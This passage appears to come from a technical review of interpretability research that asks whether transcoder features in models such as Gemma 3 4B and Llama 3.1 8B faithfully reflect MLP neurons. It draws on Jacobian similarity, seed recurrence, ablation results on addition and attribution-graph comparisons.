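To check whether transcoders respond to small changes as the MLP does, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, as Olah had proposed. They used the same measure as Lindsey and colleagues had for mixtures of linear transforms, the cosine similarity between the two matrices. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features,

J = Σ d eᵀ

where d is a feature's decoder vector and e its encoder vector. One can therefore calculate the Jacobian for any group of features separately. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

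| Features included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other features | about 0.05 |

Even a similarity of 0.3 is low, because a matrix with that similarity accounts for only 9% of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian, even with the best possible rescaling. A matrix with a similarity of 0.05 accounts for 0.25%. The score is low partly because a transcoder with 47 active features can respond to changes in at most 47 directions. But this limit doesn't fully explain the low score, because the same number of neurons, with no correction, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers and came most of the way to the best score possible with that many directions.

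A feature can combine several neurons without scoring lower on the test than a feature that copies just one. Suppose two equally active neurons read from perpendicular directions and write to perpendicular directions. A feature that copies one of them has a cosine of 0.71 with their joint Jacobian. A feature that reads the sum of their inputs and writes the sum of their outputs also scores 0.71, even though it adds false connections from each neuron's input to the other's output. The low score of the other features is therefore evidence against them, not just a result of how Shabalin and Piotrowski define neuron features.

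### Which features return with another random seed

If features are real parts of a model, training a second dictionary from a different random seed should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with TopK transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, counting a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder had a close match in the other run. The percentages here follow from their counts:

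| Features in the transcoder | Shared features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| About 1 million | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

Increasing the number of features from 262,144 to a million added hardly any shared ones. Many of the unshared features had also changed little in training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,144 features, the encoders of non-neuron features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with near zero for neuron features. Many non-neuron features therefore look arbitrary, which fits the finding of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that partly random dictionaries can score almost as well as trained ones.

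But these results depend on the kind of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,144 features, about 67,000 recurred, and at most 13,000 of those were neuron features. Most of its active features had also moved well away from their starting values. Google's Gemma 3 transcoders are also JumpReLU transcoders, so we can't assume that their non-neuron features are mostly artifacts of the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the recurring features that match no neuron.

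A feature that doesn't recur across training runs may still describe something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features varied individually, but together they covered nearly the same directions in every run. The SAEs seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

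In an artificial dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane. Features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring, while the others almost always recurred. Real structure can therefore produce unstable features, though this doesn't show that it explains all the unstable features in GPT-2. Removing four times as many of those as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction.

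### Removing features that help with addition

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B tests the importance of neuron features without using derivatives. Earlier work by Feucht and others traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in layer 18. In a public transcoder with 131,072 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 that write to the same small set of directions as these neurons. Of these, 63 closely match a neuron and 24 match less well. They subtracted the features' contributions from the original MLP's output:

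| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | No noticeable change |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

According to the paper's summary of this case, the neuron features lowered accuracy to 30.6%, but its detailed results give that figure for all 87 features together. The neuron features alone lowered accuracy by 19 points, so they clearly affect addition in the original network, but less than the summary implies.

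Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 features as artefacts of training because removing them alone had no effect. Yet removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points. The 24 may act as a backup, or addition may fail only once enough of the signal is removed. These features may also have no role of their own. Their decoder vectors overlap with the outputs of the addition neurons, so subtracting the features may simply remove more of those outputs.

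### Word pairs, colours and graph scores

Transcoder features are clearly better than neurons at detecting some very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they chose the feature or neuron that best detected it and checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that feature or neuron. It did for 75.6% of pairs with Google's transcoders and for none with neurons. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with one type of transcoder but 2.6% with an ordinary TopK transcoder, so the advantage depends heavily on training.

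On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature on average in every model tested. Such scores can mislead, because classifiers that used several neurons also detected the word pairs very accurately, even though no single neuron responded mainly to one pair.

Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". One TopK transcoder had features specific to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski could largely reconstruct these features by combining a few neurons, but they are unsure how far the original model represents such features as separate units.

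In attribution graphs with about 10 to 100 active features per token, Google's transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The higher-scoring transcoders include the sparser version for Gemma 3 4B, which had the worst KL in the earlier comparison, at 4.59 nats. A high replacement score, like a low FVU, therefore does not guarantee that transcoders reproduce the model's predictions.

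### Larger changes and other architectures

Jacobians describe only very small changes, which rarely switch features on or off, but ablations often do. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set single features to zero in TopK SAEs on three small Pythia models, which changed the set of active features in the next layer's SAE in 74 to 89% of cases. An ordinary attribution graph does not include these changes because it keeps the original set of active features.

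Li therefore built a graph that predicts the new set. In Pythia-70M, the median error in the predicted change in feature activations fell from 74% of the true change to 12%. But here too, better feature predictions gave a worse prediction of the model's behaviour. When Li decoded them back into the model, they estimated the change in subject-verb agreement less accurately than the ordinary graph did. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change than the model actually made.

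The main results of Shabalin and Piotrowski come from dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, in which every token uses the whole MLP. Many recent open models instead send each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of this kind, a transcoder had matching features for only 25.6% of the 131,584 neurons.

The evidence on cross-layer transcoders is also preliminary. In transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled that of any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. This is consistent with the argument that such features skip steps in the original network. But a feature can differ from every neuron and still represent a real computation, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether these features respond to changes as the original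 MLPs do.
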